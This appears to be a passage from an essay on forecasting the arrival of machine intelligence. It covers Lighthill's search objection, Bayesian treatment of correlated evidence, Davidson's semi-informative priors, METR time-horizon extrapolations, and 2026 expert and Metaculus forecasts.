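The mathematician James Lighthill made a different objection in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that programs which succeeded on toy problems would fail on real ones because of a combinatorial explosion. If a player has b choices at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining

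b^d positions

With 35 choices per turn, roughly the average in chess, four turns lead to 1.5 million positions and eight lead to 2.3 trillion. A computer a thousand times as fast can look ahead only two more turns in the same time. After the Lighthill report, the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

The arithmetic is correct, and the conclusion follows for blind search, but programmers already had a partial solution. A program can drop a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than one it has already examined. If it always happens to look at the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2 × b^(d/2) positions. Looking eight turns ahead in chess then takes about three million positions instead of 2.3 trillion.

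Draughts shows how far such methods could go. Burck put the number of choices in a game at 10⁴⁰, more than the fastest computer could work through in the age of the universe. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports that Jonathan Schaeffer's group in Alberta still proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. They combined search with a table of nearly 40 trillion endgame positions, so they did not have to examine most possible games.

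Learning was a more general answer to Lighthill's objection. A network of a billion weights has far more possible settings than anyone could try, but gradient descent adjusts all the weights together instead of trying each setting. Lighthill's objection therefore proved a worse forecast than Dreyfus's, though it is still a good reason to distrust a method that has worked only on small problems and has no way to narrow the possibilities.

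### Four reasons or one

Suppose a forecaster has answered these objections and accepts that each of the four grounds is real evidence. In the terms of Bayes' theorem, let each be twice as likely to appear if machine intelligence is coming within twenty years as if it is not. If the four are independent, the factors multiply:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

Someone who began with a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, would finish with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

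The four reasons are not independent, however. Cheaper computing lets researchers run the many trials that experimental design requires. Theorists use measurements from those trials to work out how large networks behave, and the same chips run the AI systems that help with the research. Someone who knew only that computing had become abundant could have guessed that the other three would progress too.

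A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose abundant computing has a probability of 80 per cent if machine intelligence is coming within twenty years and 34 per cent if it is not. When computing is abundant, each of the four signs of progress appears with a probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise with 10 per cent. The factor for one sign is

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.1) ≈ 2

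and for all four together it is

(0.8 × 0.9⁴ + 0.2 × 0.1⁴) ÷ (0.34 × 0.9⁴ + 0.66 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 2.35

The first sign raises the probability from 20 to 33 per cent. The other three together raise it only to 37 per cent, because they mostly confirm that computing is abundant, which the forecaster could already tell from the first.

The grounds lie between these cases. Some of the theory depends little on hardware. In 1965, for example, Cover used a counting argument to work out how much a single unit can store. But the theory has contributed least to recent progress, so its independence adds little to the combined case. The two strongest grounds, hardware and help from machines, are also the most closely connected.

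Shared causes also spread the forecast over a wider range of dates. If the growth of computing slows after 2027, experiments, theory and AI assistance will probably slow with it. A forecaster who treats the four as independent will expect some to make up for the failure of others, and so will give too little weight to very late dates.

The grounds reinforce one another as causes, because better algorithms multiply what each chip can achieve. But a forecaster can believe that four developments together will greatly speed up the work and still count the news of them as little more than one piece of evidence.

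### Forecasting without the four reasons

One way to avoid counting the same evidence several times is to ignore all of it. Tom Davidson did nearly this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. He imagined someone who knows only that people have been trying to build a general machine intelligence since 1956 and have not succeeded. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, then after n failures the chance in the next year is

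1 ÷ (N + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson chose N by comparison with other ambitious but feasible research goals. He favoured about 300, within a range of 100 to 1,000. The table applies the formula after 70 failures, from 1956 to 2026. Its first row uses the classical rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which starts at even odds.

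| Chance in the first year | Success within 10 years | Success within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 23% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4% |

Good's 1958 view fits this scheme. With no failures yet and a 1 in 100 chance of success in the first year, the formula gives almost exactly even odds of success within a century, which is close to his "odds on".

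Davidson also ran versions in which a trial was a fixed increase in research effort or in computing, so that recent years counted for more. Combining the versions, he put the probability at about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. The versions based on research effort and computing reintroduce hardware as a ground for the forecast. The version based on calendar years leaves hardware out, but it also ignores progress in AI. It would give the same answer in 2026 if AI had not improved since 1956, so it is a reasonable starting point but not enough on its own.

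At the other extreme, a forecaster can extrapolate ability directly. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that rate is 50 per cent. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The horizon's doubling time was 196 days over the series since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. Later in the year, other groups estimated a doubling time of about four months.

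For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours. Starting from there, the three rates imply these dates:

| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | early 2028 | late 2029 |

METR has given reasons for caution about such projections. In May 2026 it said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is where this table begins. In March it corrected its statistical model and cut the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. An error of that size moves each date by only about a third of a doubling time, so it matters much less than an error in the growth rate.

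The larger uncertainty is what a horizon means. A machine that completes half of the software tasks that take a person a year, given clear instructions, would be extraordinary, but it might still be unable to run a school or judge which research question is worth a year of work. Extrapolation also depends implicitly on the four grounds. Horizons grew while training compute grew about fivefold a year, and a forecaster who extends the line assumes that whatever produced the growth will continue.

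### What forecasters expected in 2026

Forecasts made or still current in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. In July, the forecast date for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. To qualify, a single system has to pass a short Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn a video game. The date for the first general AI system was October 2032. That question adds a two-hour Turing test and the assembly of a complicated model car, so it also depends on robotics.

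The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and forecasters with strong records, uses a far more demanding standard. The machine must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that such a machine would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply a probability of roughly 40 per cent by 2050. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

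The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than any of the grounds for it. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave even odds by 2047. It asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the date was 2116. The two dates were 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Answers to the same question can also change quickly. The date for tasks had been 2060 a year earlier, so it moved 13 years closer after a year of news.

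Individuals have changed their minds even more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In 2018 he gave a 30 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2040, from which the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs a median of perhaps 2070. His median was 2028 by April 2025, when he and his colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027*. That November he said "around 2030".

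The group's models rely heavily on the growth of time horizons and the prospect that AI systems will automate AI research. Much of its disagreement with forecasters who expect slower progress is therefore about what Good called an intelligence explosion. If skill at programming and experiments soon speeds up all AI research, and the results carry over to law, teaching and management, dates around 2030 are plausible even on a demanding definition of machine intelligence. Someone who expects the gains to stay confined to work that machines can check automatically can accept the same measurements and still put machine intelligence in the 2040s or later.
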